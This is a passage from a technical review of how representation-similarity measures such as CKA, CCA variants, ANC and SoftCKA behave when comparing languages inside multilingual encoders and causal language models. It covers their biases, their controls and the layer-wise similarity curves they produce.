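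Because the true translation competes with wrong pairings, anything that raises CKA for all pairings alike can't improve the accuracy. Accuracy still rises towards the middle layers and falls towards the output, in mBERT and more strongly in XLM-R. Accuracy is a different quantity from CKA, and batches of eight are tiny, but the rise and fall does not seem to depend on using raw CKA scores.

### More models and 378 language pairs

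Del and Fishel extended the CKA measurements to six encoders: cased and uncased mBERT, a smaller distilled model trained to imitate mBERT, a 16-layer XLM that covers 100 languages, and both sizes of XLM-R. To compare models with different numbers of layers, they expressed each layer's depth as a fraction of the model's total. All six followed the same general pattern.

Models that transfer better between languages mostly had higher curves, with XLM-R at the top and the distilled model at the bottom. But XLM-R Base scored higher than XLM-R Large, although Large transfers better, so the height of the curve doesn't reliably predict which of two models will transfer better. Del and Fishel suggest, but didn't test, that Large may have useless dimensions that differ between languages, and that CKA picks these up.

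To look more closely at individual languages, they computed CKA at every layer for all 378 pairs of 28 languages. The data came from the extended XNLI collection that Singh and colleagues released, and this time included Thai. Most pairs followed the usual curve, with similarity peaking at layer 7 in XLM-R and layer 8 in mBERT.

A few language pairs scored far lower than the rest. At layer 7 of XLM-R, nearly all of these involved Hindi or Urdu, which were far from every other language and formed their own branch when Del and Fishel clustered the scores. Swahili and Thai were also isolated, though less clearly. mBERT had more outliers. Thai was the most distant because the uncased mBERT had never been trained on it.

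A shortage of training text may explain the other cases, but so may poor translation. Translation software produced much of the extended collection, and Conneau and colleagues point out that the quality of a translation system depends on how much data it had and how similar the two languages are. A bad translation lowers CKA even if the model treats both languages the same way. However, all four outliers in XLM-R are among XNLI's original 15 languages, not the 14 that Singh and colleagues added with Google Translate, even though those 14 include Kazakh and Uzbek, which also have fairly little text.

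This doesn't prove that the translations are at fault. Hindi and Urdu are closely related, so they could equally have ended up together because of how XLM-R represents them. Running the same comparison on the 7,500 professionally translated examples, or on FLORES, would help separate the two explanations. Until then, "outside the shared space" is best read as describing CKA scores on this corpus.

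### How much the reanalysis settles

The steady decline is not a general property of mBERT, because it disappears when either the index or the pooling changes. Singh and colleagues drew a broad conclusion from one combination of the two. Sample size cannot explain the disagreement either. For two unrelated tables with 768 neurons each, the mean squared CCA expected by chance is about 768 divided by one less than the number of sentences, which is only 0.05 for 15,000 sentences.

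It is much less certain that SVCCA and CKA are right and PWCCA is wrong. In the ANC paper, Del and Fishel doubt PWCCA because its result contradicts several studies of mBERT's behaviour, which suggest that languages do align. That is a sensible reason, but anyone who chooses an index because it agrees with the evidence from transfer cannot then use its scores as independent evidence about why transfer works. CKA does not always agree with that evidence either. In the same paper, Normformer's CKA between languages drops to almost zero in the upper layers while transfer remains good.

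The case against the [CLS] vectors is stronger because it doesn't depend on choosing the similarity index that gives the expected answer. Averaged vectors work better for finding a sentence's translation, a test that uses neither CKA nor CCA. This is evidence, independent of the similarity curves, that an average represents the sentence better.

It is still unclear why PWCCA falls steadily on [CLS] vectors when SVCCA and CKA do not. All three indexes could be correct, because they weight directions differently. The largest directions dominate CKA, and Del and Fishel's SVCCA kept only 20 directions, while PWCCA spreads its weight over many more. If the languages' representations became more similar along the few largest directions but less similar along many small ones, CKA and SVCCA would rise and PWCCA would fall. Comparing the correlations direction by direction would test this explanation.

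Both sides also drew conclusions that their similarity indexes can't support. Singh and colleagues wrote that mBERT does not place translations near each other in a common space, while Del and Fishel wrote that languages converge to a shared space. PWCCA and CKA don't measure where vectors lie, because both subtract each language's average vector first.

Two languages can occupy separate regions of a model's vector space and still have similar arrangements within them, as a small example from Rahamim and Belinkov shows. They took mBERT's last-layer vectors for ten English and ten Arabic sentences and plotted them in two dimensions, using a method designed to keep neighbours together. The points grouped by language rather than meaning. Yet at the same layer, CKA distinguished the correct translation from random alternatives in 86% to 91% of cases, depending on the pooling.

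### A family tree inside a shared space

The family tree that Singh and colleagues treated as further evidence against a common space can't show whether the languages have little or almost everything in common. Hierarchical clustering depends on which languages are more similar than others, and it produces a tree whether the scores are high or low. Suppose Danish and Swedish have a similarity of 0.95, and each has a similarity of 0.90 to Turkish. The procedure joins Danish and Swedish first and then adds Turkish. The branches would be the same if the scores were 0.25 and 0.20.

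Del and Fishel's results include a case of this. The tree they built from CKA scores at layer 7 of XLM-R, where the languages are most similar, also followed the language families. The Slavic languages grouped together, and the Scandinavian languages were close to each other. Kudugunta and colleagues found family groups in their translation model too. Towards the top of its encoder, the groups became clearer while the languages as a whole became more similar. A common arrangement of sentences, with smaller differences that follow family lines, would explain both findings.

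*How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* found that mBERT's average vectors for related languages tend to be close together. Del and Fishel point out that these averages can't fully explain the tree, because CKA removes them and the tree is still there. The sentence vectors must also be arranged more similarly in related languages. Some of this similarity may come from the text rather than the model, since Danish and Swedish translations of a sentence usually have much the same word order and divide up the meaning in similar ways.

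The evidence partly supports the tokenization argument for the lowest layers. *mPLM-Sim* (2023) measured similarity between languages in Glot500, an encoder for about 500 languages, and compared it with several linguistic measures. The correlation with shared vocabulary was high in the first layer and decreased in later layers. This fits the finding by Singh and colleagues that counting common subwords reproduces the trees from mBERT's early layers. However, the correlations with language family, geography and syntax peaked at layer 1 or 2, earlier than mBERT would suggest, since its trees kept improving until layer 6. The layer where similarity best matched family relationships also varied widely between families. It was layer 1 for the Atlantic–Congo languages of Africa and layer 6 for the Mayan languages.

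Related languages can end up with similar representations without sharing subwords, at least in a translation model. Serbian and Croatian are so close that many linguists consider them varieties of one language, but they share no subwords in the data of Kudugunta and colleagues because Serbian is in Cyrillic and Croatian in Latin script. Even so, they were each other's nearest neighbours in the initial token vectors, and their representations nearly coincided by the top of the encoder. The model must have picked up the relationship from how words are used and from their English translations. This example doesn't show whether mBERT could do the same without translated text.

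### Where the peak lies

The studies of mBERT that used averaged vectors agree on the shape of the curve but not on the layer where it peaks.

| Study | Model | Text | Pooling and measure | Highest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | mBERT, uncased | XNLI, sentence pairs | [CLS], PWCCA | first layers |
| Muller and colleagues | mBERT, 104 languages | PUD | mean, CKA | layer 5 |
| Rahamim and Belinkov | mBERT, cased | XNLI, single sentences | mean, success rate with CKA | layer 6 |
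| Del and Fishel | mBERT | extended XNLI | mean, CKA | layer 8 |
| Del and Fishel | XLM-R | extended XNLI | mean, CKA | layer 7 |
| Rahamim and Belinkov | XLM-R | XNLI, single sentences | success rate with CKA | layer 7 |

Part of the gap between layers 5 and 8 may come from how the layers are numbered. Muller and colleagues start from 1 in some tables and from 0 in others, so their layer 5 could be layer 6 in another study.

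The remaining difference has several possible sources. Muller and colleagues mention 104 languages, which identifies their model as the cased mBERT, whereas Del and Fishel's remark about Thai suggests that they used the uncased one to compare 28 languages. The texts also differ. Unlike PUD, XNLI includes telephone conversations, letters and fiction, and much of its extended version is machine translated. Muller and colleagues also removed the special tokens before averaging, a step that Del and Fishel do not mention. [CLS] and [SEP] are the same in every language, so leaving them in adds something to each average that does not come from the words. No study has changed these factors one at a time, so it is not known which of them moves the peak.

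The peak may not be sharp enough for this to matter much. In Rahamim and Belinkov's test with averaged vectors and random alternatives, the success rate in mBERT was between 94.8% and 95.9% at every layer from 5 to 8. Each figure had a spread of two to three percentage points, which is larger than the differences between them. A change of corpus or language pair could therefore easily shift the maximum by a layer or two.

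The heights of the curves are even harder to compare, because small samples push CKA upwards and the studies used different sample sizes. Muller and colleagues computed CKA from 1,000 sentences, and Del and Fishel used 15,000 examples. If one study found a value of 0.78 at layer 5 and another found a lower value, the languages in the second study would not necessarily be less alike.

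## Tests of whether CKA can be trusted here

Normformer, the model in which Del and Fishel found almost no CKA similarity between languages despite good transfer, is one of three versions of XLM-R Base that they trained from scratch on 50 million sentences, drawn evenly from English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. The versions differ only in where they apply LayerNorm, the rescaling step:

- Post-LN, the original transformer design, rescales after each addition: LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)).
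- Pre-LN rescales the input to each step and leaves the sum alone: x + Sublayer(LayerNorm(x)).
- Normformer is a Pre-LN model with extra rescaling inside each layer.

Each model was fine-tuned on English XNLI examples and tested in English, French and Bulgarian, but not in Estonian, which XNLI doesn't include. The accuracies were nearly equal.

| Model | English | French | Bulgarian |
|---|---|---|---|
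| Post-LN | 79% | 72% | 70% |
| Pre-LN | 81% | 72% | 72% |
| Normformer | 79% | 72% | 71% |

Next they computed CKA between languages at every layer of the pretrained models, using 10,000 mean-pooled sentence pairs from the extended XNLI collection. In the Post-LN and Pre-LN models, CKA was fairly high throughout. In Normformer, it rose over layers 0 to 5, then fell to near zero at layer 6 and stayed there up to the output. A second Normformer, trained from different starting weights, gave the same result.

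Other measures gave different results from CKA in these upper layers. For each English sentence, Del and Fishel searched all 10,000 French sentences for the one whose vector had the highest cosine similarity. In layers 6 to 12, this was the correct translation more than half the time, compared with a chance rate of one in 10,000. SVCCA and PWCCA scores were about 0.5 to 0.8 in the same layers.

The matching test is better evidence against CKA than the transfer accuracies are, because it uses the same averaged vectors from layers 6 to 11 that had near-zero CKA scores. The fine-tuned classifier doesn't use those vectors directly. It uses the top layer's [CLS] vectors, which were similar across languages by CKA after fine-tuning; only the averaged vectors stayed near zero. The transfer accuracies therefore don't contradict CKA at the point where the classifier makes its decision.

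### Average neuron-wise correlation

To define ANC, Del and Fishel's alternative to CKA, let xᵢ be the values of neuron i over the English sentences and yᵢ its values over their French translations. Then

ANC(X, Y) = (1/p) · Σᵢ |corr(xᵢ, yᵢ)|

for a layer with p neurons. In Normformer, ANC rises and then declines moderately, with no collapse at layer 6. It also gives the rise-and-fall curve for mBERT and XLM-R, reaching about 0.7 at the best layers. Del and Fishel went on to apply it to much larger models.

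ANC assumes that each neuron plays the same role across languages. If neuron 5 marked questions in English and neuron 9 marked them in French, ANC would miss the correspondence. The assumption is reasonable within a single network, and an average correlation of 0.7 suggests it holds fairly well.

The absolute value is harder to justify. Del and Fishel include it because a network can turn a negative correlation into a positive one with a negative weight in the next layer. But that layer applies the same weights to both languages, so it can't reverse the sign for French alone. A neuron with a correlation of −1 counts as perfectly shared, although a classifier fitted to English would interpret its French values with the wrong sign. ANC also ignores each neuron's average and spread, so a high score doesn't show that French values have converged on the English ones, which is the condition Del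 and Fishel want to test.

Del and Fishel required ANC to reproduce the known similarity curve in mBERT and XLM-R. Its agreement with CKA on those models is therefore not quite independent confirmation, although ANC's formula does not guarantee that agreement.

### When a few directions decide the score

CKA can be near zero when other measures are not, possibly because a few directions with very large variance dominate the score. In the following example, which has eight sentences and three neurons, the first two neurons have the same values in both languages, and the third has larger values that are uncorrelated between them.

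| Neuron | Values over sentences 1 to 8 |
|---|---|
| First, both languages | 2, −2, 0, 0, 2, −2, 0, 0 |
| Second, both languages | 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 1, −1 |
| Third, English | 3, 3, 3, 3, −3, −3, −3, −3 |
| Third, French | 3, 3, −3, −3, −3, −3, 3, 3 |

Every row averages zero, and different neurons are uncorrelated with each other. The squared values add up to 16 for the first neuron, 4 for the second and 72 for the third. Only the first two contribute to the numerator of CKA, but all three contribute to the denominator:

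CKA = (16² + 4²) / (16² + 4² + 72²) = 272 / 5456 ≈ 0.05

The neuron-wise correlations are 1, 1 and 0, so ANC is 2/3. The average CCA correlation is also 2/3. Sentences 1, 2, 5 and 6 have identical vectors in both languages, so matching by nearest vector would be right for half the sentences. A classifier that relied on the first neuron would transfer perfectly.

A dominant neuron can also raise CKA. If the large neuron were the same in both languages and the two small ones were uncorrelated, CKA would be 5184/5456, or about 0.95, while ANC would be 1/3.

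The first case resembles Normformer, which had low CKA, higher CCA scores and about half the sentences matched, so it may explain those results. Del and Fishel suggest that CKA's weighting by variance, its denominator or both may be responsible, but do not establish the cause.

There is good evidence that a few directions can dominate CKA in image classifiers. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied large networks in which CKA showed long runs of consecutive layers to be almost identical. In these layers, the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) accounted for most of the variance. As its share approaches 100%, CKA reduces to

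CKA ≈ (u₁ · v₁)²

where u₁ and v₁ are the first principal components of the two tables, written as patterns over the examples. Nothing else about the representations then affects the score.

A small group of images produced this component. Their values on it were orders of magnitude larger than the median, and they shared a simple feature, such as a blue background. In a network with the same architecture but different starting weights, the dominant images had white backgrounds. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the most dominant 10% of images, the similar-looking blocks of layers disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1% was enough.

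### Moving one sentence

A theorem explains why so few examples can have such a large effect. CKA ignores a shift that applies to every sentence in a language, but Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, show that it is very sensitive to a shift that applies to only some of them. Take a centred table X and make a copy in which a subset S of the rows stays put while all the others move a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the table and its copy tends to

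[ρ/(1 − ρ)] · [‖mean of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²] · √PR

Here ρ is the fraction of rows in S, and PR is the participation ratio of X, a measure of its effective number of dimensions:

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. PR is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and equals the number of neurons if every direction varies equally.

Moving one sentence's vector affects CKA in the same way as moving all the others in the opposite direction. S then contains a single row. With 10,000 sentences, a participation ratio of 25 and an outlier whose original vector had typical length, the limit of CKA is √25/9,999, or about 0.0005. Two tables can therefore have a CKA close to zero even if they are identical for 9,999 of the 10,000 sentences.

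Such a shift has no effect on what the network does if the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues also developed an optimisation procedure that could make CKA between networks high or low without substantially changing the networks' behaviour. This doesn't mean that ordinary training produces such changes.

The matching accuracy suggests that if either a very large neuron or a few outlier sentences dominate CKA in Normformer, the outliers are more likely. A very large neuron that varied independently in English and French across all 10,000 sentences would dominate the cosines as well as CKA. The nearest French vector would then usually belong to an unrelated sentence with a similar value on that neuron, which is hard to reconcile with matching that succeeds more than half the time. A few sentences with extreme values could bring CKA close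 to zero while leaving the matching of the rest largely intact. Recomputing CKA without the sentences that have the longest vectors would test this explanation.

The same check would be useful for Hindi and Urdu, which scored far below other languages when Del and Fishel compared 28 languages in XLM-R. A few broken lines in the Hindi file could lower its CKA with every other language.

### Chance similarity in small samples

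CKA is also positive for unrelated data, and it is higher when there are few sentences and many neurons. In a high-dimensional space, two random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so their dot product is small compared with the dot product of either vector with itself. Each language's sentence-by-sentence table of dot products therefore has large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which makes the two languages' tables similar whether or not the sentences are translations.

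Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random data. When both tables have p neurons and n examples, it simplifies to

chance CKA ≈ p / (n + p + 1)

This assumes isotropic data, meaning the neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The studies of multilingual encoders used very different numbers of sentences, so their chance levels differ greatly.

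| Study | Sentences | Neurons | Chance CKA if isotropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muller and colleagues, mBERT | 1,000 | 768 | 0.43 |
| Del and Fishel, Normformer | 10,000 | 768 | 0.07 |
| Del and Fishel's earlier study, mBERT | 15,000 | 768 | 0.05 |
| Rahamim and Belinkov, each batch | 8 | 768 | 0.99 |

The first row already uses all 1,000 sentences in PUD, so nobody can reduce the problem by adding more from that corpus.

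Real representations are far from isotropic, which makes the true bias smaller. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all random reorderings of one table's rows:

average shuffled CKA = √(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1)

With 1,000 sentences and a participation ratio of 50 in both languages, chance CKA is 0.05 rather than 0.43. In the eight-sentence example, the participation ratio is 92²/5456, or 1.55, so chance CKA is 1.55/7, or 0.22. The actual score is only 0.05 because the two versions of the large neuron are exactly uncorrelated when the sentences are in the correct order, while shuffling usually makes them correlated to some degree. If the eight patterns were repeated to make 10,000 sentences, CKA would stay at 0.05 but chance CKA would fall to 0.0002.

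The bias also affects languages that really are similar. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove this for two sets of isotropic vectors with a common signal. If the number of examples stays fixed while the number of neurons grows, CKA tends to 1, however weak the signal. In their set-up the expected score works out at roughly

t + (1 − t) · p/(n + p)

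where t is the CKA that an unlimited number of examples would give.

Muller and colleagues' highest CKA between English and Russian was 0.78, measured on 1,000 sentences. If mBERT's neurons were isotropic, the true value would be about 0.61. With a participation ratio of 50, the same correction gives about 0.77. The true value is probably between these two, but narrowing the range would require knowing the participation ratio at that layer.

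ANC also has a chance level above zero, because absolute correlations can't cancel out when averaged. With n sentences and roughly normal values, it is about √(2/(πn)), which is 0.025 for 1,000 sentences and 0.008 for 10,000. Unlike CKA's chance level, it doesn't grow with the number of neurons.

### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonals cause the problem, the standard remedy removes them. Let K be the table of dot products between English sentences with its diagonal set to zero, and L the same for French. Let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their i-th rows. The corrected numerator is

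H(K, L) = [1/(n(n − 3))] · [ Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σᵢkᵢ)(Σᵢlᵢ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) · Σᵢkᵢlᵢ ]

and debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). The first sum compares the two tables entry by entry, as in ordinary CKA but without the diagonals. The other two terms take care of centring, so the sentence vectors need no centring beforehand.

The debiased score can be slightly negative, and it averages exactly zero over shuffled pairings if both terms in the denominator are positive. Shi and colleagues calculate that its standard deviation over shuffles of n sentences is √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is 0.0014 for 1,000 sentences and 0.22 for eight. With debiasing, PUD is large enough for a reliable comparison with chance, but a single batch of eight sentences still gives a very noisy score.

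The correction makes a large difference when there are few examples. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a paper on identifying which language model another was derived from, notes that one existing method uses only 200 text samples. It found that CKA between unrelated random representations can approach 1 in such conditions, and that debiasing largely removes this similarity.

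Debiased CKA is still biased. The estimates in its numerator and denominator are each correct on average, but their ratio generally isn't, and *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) states that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found that the error from the ratio is much smaller than the error from recording only a sample of neurons. Sampling neurons makes debiased CKA too low, and it can be close to zero even for perfectly aligned populations. This sampling error matters for brain recordings, but not for comparing languages at one layer of an encoder, where experimenters have all the neurons.

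Debiasing also does not prevent a few directions from dominating the score. Nguyen and colleagues used a debiased estimator throughout, and a small group of images still determined their results.

### Shuffled controls and calibration

A simpler safeguard is to recompute the score after shuffling one language's sentences, which keeps each table's own structure but breaks the pairing between translations. Murphy and colleagues showed the value of this control by comparing image classifiers with brain responses to the same pictures. Ordinary CKA increased over the classifiers' layers in the same way whether or not they shuffled the brain data, so this seemingly meaningful pattern did not depend on the correct pairing. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, the shuffled and correctly ordered data gave equal scores. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the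 correctly ordered brain scans.

A curve of raw CKA can therefore rise even when the paired examples are unrelated. In a multilingual encoder, this could happen if the participation ratio, which measures how many directions the sentence vectors effectively vary along, were higher in the middle layers. Chance CKA would then rise in those layers and fall afterwards, even with the translations in random order.

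Gröger and colleagues turn the control into a general correction. They shuffle the rows of one table at least 200 times and compute the score each time. With the actual score included, they sort the results and take the value τ at the 95th percentile. The calibrated score is

max( (score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

so anything that chance could easily produce becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1. On simulated data, this gave nearly the same results as debiased CKA. Unlike debiasing, it works for any index with a known maximum, including PWCCA and ANC.

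The calibration method was applied to the claim that vision models and language models become more alike as they improve. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 when similarity was measured by how many nearest neighbours two models have in common. All 204 pairs of models were still more similar than expected by chance.

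Shi and colleagues dispute part of this conclusion. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the highest score across all combinations of layers, and the chance level of that maximum depends on the layers with the highest participation ratios. In one family of language models, this calibration changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. Calibration did not reverse the trend when the layer was fixed at the middle or end of the model.

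Studies of languages compare the same layer across languages, so they mostly avoid the search over layers. But the chance level can still differ between layers, and subtracting it can change which layer has the highest similarity. Debiased CKA is more convenient for a layer-by-layer curve because its chance level is zero at every layer.

Shuffling is harder with XNLI because its opening sentences repeat, so the rows are not independent. Gröger and colleagues assume for their guarantee that any row could change places with any other, and for grouped data they recommend shuffles that preserve the groups. For XNLI, that would mean keeping together the three examples that share an opening sentence, though it would be simpler to use each opening sentence only once.

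Pooling also needs a control. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) identify averaging over tokens as a confounder when the two sets of representations are unrelated, and they shuffled image–caption pairs to examine it. They studied text generated by a different kind of language model, so their result doesn't show how large any such effect is in mBERT.

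### Can CKA recognise a translation?

Shuffling doesn't show why translations are more similar than random pairs. The reason may be their shared meaning, but translations also tend to have similar lengths and the same numbers and question marks. The harder version of Rahamim and Belinkov's translation test partly addresses this by using wrong candidates that resemble the right ones, and CKA often failed it.

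Small samples inflate the scores of all the candidates in this test. With eight sentences, a table has at most seven effective dimensions after centring, and Shi and colleagues' formula puts chance CKA at PR/7 if both languages have the same participation ratio (PR). The correct and wrong translations can all score high, with little difference between them. The ranking can still be right, but noise can reverse it more easily. Some of CKA's failures may therefore come from the small batches and not from the index itself. Rahamim and Belinkov could not run PWCCA or SVCCA for comparison, because both need more examples than neurons.

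Rahamim and Belinkov built the test to evaluate ContraSim, a similarity index that learns what to compare. A small network maps each sentence vector to a new 128-dimensional vector. Training moves the new vectors of a sentence and its translation closer together and pushes those of other sentences away. The similarity of two batches is the average dot product between the new vectors of matching sentences. They trained the network on one pair of languages and tested it on the others.

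| mBERT layer, [CLS] vectors | CKA, similar candidates | ContraSim, similar candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 41.9% | 45.4% |
| 4 | 33.4% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 49.3% | 99.1% |
| 8 | 56.1% | 99.7% |
| 12 | 52.8% | 98.9% |

ContraSim's accuracy jumps between layers 3 and 5 and then hardly changes. The information needed to recognise a translation is evidently still present at the top of the network, even for language pairs ContraSim was not trained on. CKA misses much of it because it weights directions by their variance, whereas ContraSim learns which directions to use. Versions of ContraSim trained without the wrong examples, only to bring translations together, did far worse, with accuracies of 26% and 32% at layer 12.

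These results don't make ContraSim a better measure of how mBERT arranges its languages. Its training rewards discarding differences between languages, so a high score shows that a shared representation can be recovered from the vectors, but not that the vectors already have the same geometry.

Rahamim and Belinkov's other language test is more favourable to CKA. They repeated the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues on English BERT models that differed only in their starting weights. CKA matched 72% of layers correctly on news text and 77% on Wikipedia, compared with 38% and 55% for PWCCA. This partly resolves the doubt raised by the original test on translation models, where CCA did better than CKA.

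### Height and shape

The height of a CKA curve doesn't reliably show how much two languages share, and a score of 0.8 doesn't mean they share 80% of their representations. Muller and colleagues' 0.78 includes an unknown amount of chance similarity. However large the sample, a score can also depend mainly on a few high-variance directions or unusual sentences. Two languages can score 0.95 while differing in most neurons, or score near zero even though a simple search can match their sentences.

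Differences in CKA scores between models are also hard to interpret. XLM-R Base scored higher than XLM-R Large. Small samples don't readily explain this, because Large has more neurons and would normally have the higher chance level. Dominant directions could explain it, which would fit Del and Fishel's suggestion about useless dimensions in Large.

The rise and fall in similarity across layers is better supported, at least in mBERT and XLM-R. A table's participation ratio can't exceed its number of neurons, so with 15,000 sentences and 768 neurons the average shuffled CKA is at most 768/14,999, or 0.051, at any layer. Chance similarity can't explain a rise or fall larger than that. It could have exaggerated the peak in Muller and colleagues' smaller sample, but the larger sample produced the same general curve. In Rahamim and Belinkov's test, accuracy in picking out translations also rises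 and falls, and ANC, which gives every neuron equal weight, shows the same pattern.

A fall in CKA alone can exaggerate how much the languages separate. In Normformer, CKA collapses at layer 6, while ANC and sentence matching decline only moderately. The fall near the output of mBERT is gentler and appears in several measures, so it probably reflects a real change in how the model arranges sentences. But ContraSim still reaches 99% accuracy at layer 12, which shows that this change does not erase what translations have in common.

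## The curve in larger and generative models

The CKA curves for mBERT and XLM-R come from encoders that have at most 550 million parameters (adjustable weights) and were trained to fill in masked words. Most of today's large language models are instead causal models, trained to predict the next word of a text. An encoder can use the whole sentence to compute a word's vector, whereas a causal model can use only that word and the ones before it.

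### Nine models measured with ANC

Del and Fishel looked for the rise and fall in four sizes of XLM-R and five sizes of XGLM, a family of multilingual causal models. The XLM-R models range from 270 million parameters in 12 layers to 10.7 billion in 48, and the XGLM models from 564 million to 7.5 billion. They measured similarity with ANC, which averages how strongly each neuron's values correlate between two languages. Every comparison paired English with French, German, Russian or Estonian.

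Similarity rose and then fell in all nine models, so the pattern is not limited to small models or to training on masked words. But masked-word and generative training both require the top layer to single out a particular word in the language of the text.

This generalisation rests on ANC because Del and Fishel did not report CKA for XGLM or the larger XLM-R models. ANC is better suited to comparing models of different sizes, because the CKA expected by chance rises with the number of neurons. With 1,000 sentences and isotropic vectors, it would reach 0.80 for 4,096 neurons. However, the sample of languages is narrow, since all five are European and only Russian uses a non-Latin script.

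### CKA and cosine similarity in causal models

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) used ordinary CKA to look for the layers where languages are most alike. They took the vector of the last token in each of 203 chemistry exam questions and averaged linear CKA over pairs of languages. They also computed a language specificity score, the average cosine similarity of unrelated questions in the same language minus that of unrelated questions in different languages. The score is near zero if the vectors don't cluster by language.

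They then selected the layers with above-average CKA and low specificity:

| Model | Layers in the model | Selected layers | Mean CKA over all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 8–23 | 0.65 |
| BLOOM-7b1 | 30 | 5–22 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 19–24 | 0.51 |

The first two bands are consistent with a peak in the middle layers, but they are weak evidence that CKA falls in the late layers, because their upper edges depend partly on the specificity score, which rises sharply after layer 23 in Llama. Li and colleagues also chose each model's cutoff after looking at its curve. With a slightly looser cutoff, Qwen's band reached layer 26, so CKA was still above average two layers from the output. Similarity between languages in Qwen may therefore peak well past the middle.

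The heights of the curve are also uncertain because there are so few questions. If each language had a participation ratio of 50, shuffling the questions would still give a CKA of about 0.25.

Several other studies use cosine similarity, which compares a sentence's vector directly with that of its translation. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found that the similarity between factual prompts and their English versions in LLaMA2 and BLOOM peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers and fell in the final ones. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) found an earlier peak for questions given to Llama 3.1, about a third of the way through the layers.

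Cosine similarity between averaged token vectors has its own weakness, which is that it rises with sentence length, whatever the sentences mean (Mitra and Kumar, 2026, *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*). The token vectors in a typical language model share a large component, and averaging n tokens preserves it while shrinking the random variation around it by a factor of √n. In the causal model Mistral-7B, the ratio of the two sentences' lengths accounted for 23% of the variance in English–French similarity and 33% in English–German.

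The size of the common component can change from layer to layer, unlike sentence length, so it could produce part of a rise and fall in similarity. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) avoids much of this problem by subtracting the cosine similarity of unrelated sentences from that of translations. The difference was still largest in the middle layers.

Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA instead and report a value of 0.9997 for Mistral, but this value is a poor measure of how much the languages share. They computed CKA within each sentence pair, using only tokens that appear in both languages, and required a minimum of just three such tokens. With three tokens and thousands of neurons, even unrelated isotropic vectors would have a CKA of about 0.999.

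### How SoftCKA works

Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, avoid pooling altogether. Their score, SoftCKA, compares every token in a sentence with every token in its translation. Let xᵢ be the vector of the i-th English token and yⱼ that of the j-th French token. The similarity of the two tokens is

K₁₂[i, j] = exp(−‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 if the vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The next step is to centre this table by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back the overall average. The sum of the squared entries is then h₁₂. Comparing the English tokens with each other gives h₁₁ in the same way, and the French tokens give h₂₂. The final score adds these up over all sentence pairs s:

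SoftCKA = Σₛ h₁₂ / √(Σₛ h₁₁ · Σₛ h₂₂)

Despite its name, SoftCKA differs from CKA in an important way, because it measures distances between English vectors and French ones.

Suppose an English sentence has two tokens whose vectors are far apart, and the two French tokens have the same two vectors. All the tables are then [1, 0; 0, 1], the squared entries of each centred table sum to 1, and SoftCKA is 1. If we shift both French vectors a long way in the same direction, every entry of K₁₂ drops to almost 0 and so does SoftCKA, while ordinary CKA stays at 1.

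If we swap the two French tokens instead, SoftCKA remains 1. The score depends on whether the two sets of token vectors occupy the same region and spread out in the same directions, but not on which token matches which. Two unrelated sentences could therefore score well above zero. A shuffled control would measure how high they score. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) applies such a control to CKA between separately trained monolingual models.

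### Ordinary and hybrid models

Bandarkar and colleagues computed SoftCKA on FLORES sentences between English and 13 other languages. These included Hindi, Thai, Lithuanian and Bambara, a far more varied set than Del and Fishel's. In ordinary causal models, the score rose smoothly towards the middle layers and fell in the final ones. Since SoftCKA responds to offsets, the fall could mean that the languages move apart, that their tokens spread out differently, or both.

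The study focused mainly on hybrid models. Full attention, as in the original transformer, compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Hybrid models replace most full-attention layers with recurrent ones, which process the text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. A common design has three recurrent layers followed by one with full attention.

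The study matched four hybrids with the most similar ordinary models available:

| Hybrid model | Counterpart | Languages less similar to English in the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | Granite-4.0-Micro | 13 of 13 |
| Ring-mini-linear-2.0 | Ring-mini-2.0 | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10 of 13 |
| OLMo-Hybrid | OLMo-3-7B | mixed |

Most of the pairs also differ in other ways, so the lower similarity is hard to attribute to the recurrent layers. The best-controlled pair, OLMo, showed no consistent difference, but its developers deliberately left multilingual text out of the training data. The hybrids were also not consistently worse at transferring their abilities from English to other languages.

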